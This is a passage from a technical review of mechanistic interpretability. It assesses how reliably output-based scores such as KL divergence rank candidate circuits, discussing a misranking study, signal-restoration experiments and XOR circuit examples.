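| The same, with integrated gradients | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Other scores did little better. Across all four methods, the misranking rate under resampling was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for a score based on probability differences.

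Context distortion is a proposed explanation for why a circuit can score better than one that reproduces the model's behaviour more closely. Under this explanation, ablation changes the inputs to the components inside the circuit, so the circuit runs under conditions that never occur in the full model. A circuit that copes well with those conditions can then get the better score.

One test used 100 misranked pairs of circuits in which the gap in agreement was at least half a percentage point and KL divergence made the same mistake on both sets of prompts. The test restored the full model's original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and left the circuits unchanged. In 96 of the 100 pairs, restoring some set of these connections reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough, typically a single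 group that fed into one component.

### How much the misranking study shows

Top-answer agreement also measures output, so the circuit with the lower KL divergence in a misranked pair doesn't necessarily have the wrong mechanism. If the model gives "John" 51% and "Mary" 49%, a circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has the wrong top answer but a KL divergence of only 0.0008 nats. A circuit that gives them 99% and 1% has the right top answer but a divergence of 1.57 nats. Geng and colleagues would count a pair like this as misranked if it were typical of the prompts, even though the circuit with the lower divergence matches the model's probabilities better.

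Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can legitimately disagree, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism. Their claim is about how often the measures disagree and how much agreement with the model is lost when they do. The resampling results are less alarming than the disagreement rates suggest, because the average loss for circuits found by search algorithms was one or two percentage points, or one or two of the 100 test prompts. Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap when they counted pairs of circuits whose ranking reversed, so some reversals may be sampling noise between circuits that are about equally good.

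Some losses were larger. Among the edited circuits for the four ordinary tasks, 333 of the 2,879 pairs misranked under resampling involved a loss of at least five points, as did 10,607 of the 16,234 pairs misranked under zero ablation.

The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than is harder to dismiss. The circuits and their agreement scores stayed the same, and only the ablation used to compute KL divergence changed, so differences between KL divergence and agreement can't explain the increase. At 53.4%, choosing the circuit with the lower divergence was no better than choosing at random. But Geng and colleagues measured agreement under resampling, so this shows that divergence under zero ablation is a poor guide to behaviour under resampling, not which ablation comes closer to the mechanism. Miller and colleagues had already found that the choice of ablation can determine which circuit is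 correct.

The restoration experiment's result of 96 out of 100 shows that the ranking of two circuits often depends on a few of the overwritten signals. It is weaker evidence that the restored ranking is the right one, because Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair. If restoring signals merely scrambled the ranking of two similar circuits, ten independent attempts would almost certainly reverse it at least once. Requiring the same set to work on new prompts guards against lucky results on particular prompts, but not against a set that happens to favour one circuit on all of them. Geng and colleagues also warn that restored signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute on its own.

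### What output-based scores can still rule out

Despite these results, a large divergence still counts against an explanation. If Q is far from P, something is wrong with either the explanation or the method used to derive Q. The method matters because, as the misranking study shows, the ablation can give a good circuit a high divergence. The case against a circuit is therefore strongest when its divergence stays high under the ablation that best fits the claim.

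Output-based scores can also rule out more rival explanations when researchers test more interventions. The two XOR circuits give the same outputs on all four normal inputs but different outputs on half of the possible swaps. When one trained model had to produce all the alternative attention weights, the weights could not move as far from the originals. Copying the whole MLP, and then only the connected part of the direction, exposed an illusion that a single intervention had produced. Bushnaq and colleagues apply the same idea on a larger scale by testing combinations of subcomponents.

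Testing more interventions helps only if the explanation's predictions are fixed beforehand. Sutter and colleagues could match an algorithm's response to every swap because they could adjust their map to fit it. If a researcher fixes the locations of the variables, or at least the type of map, before testing on new swaps, the explanation has a real chance of failing.

Whether the remaining rival explanations matter depends on how someone will use the explanation. The two circuits are interchangeable for predicting the output of XOR, but not for changing the network. Switching off the "A and B" gate in the first circuit would turn XOR into "A or B", while the other circuit has no such gate.
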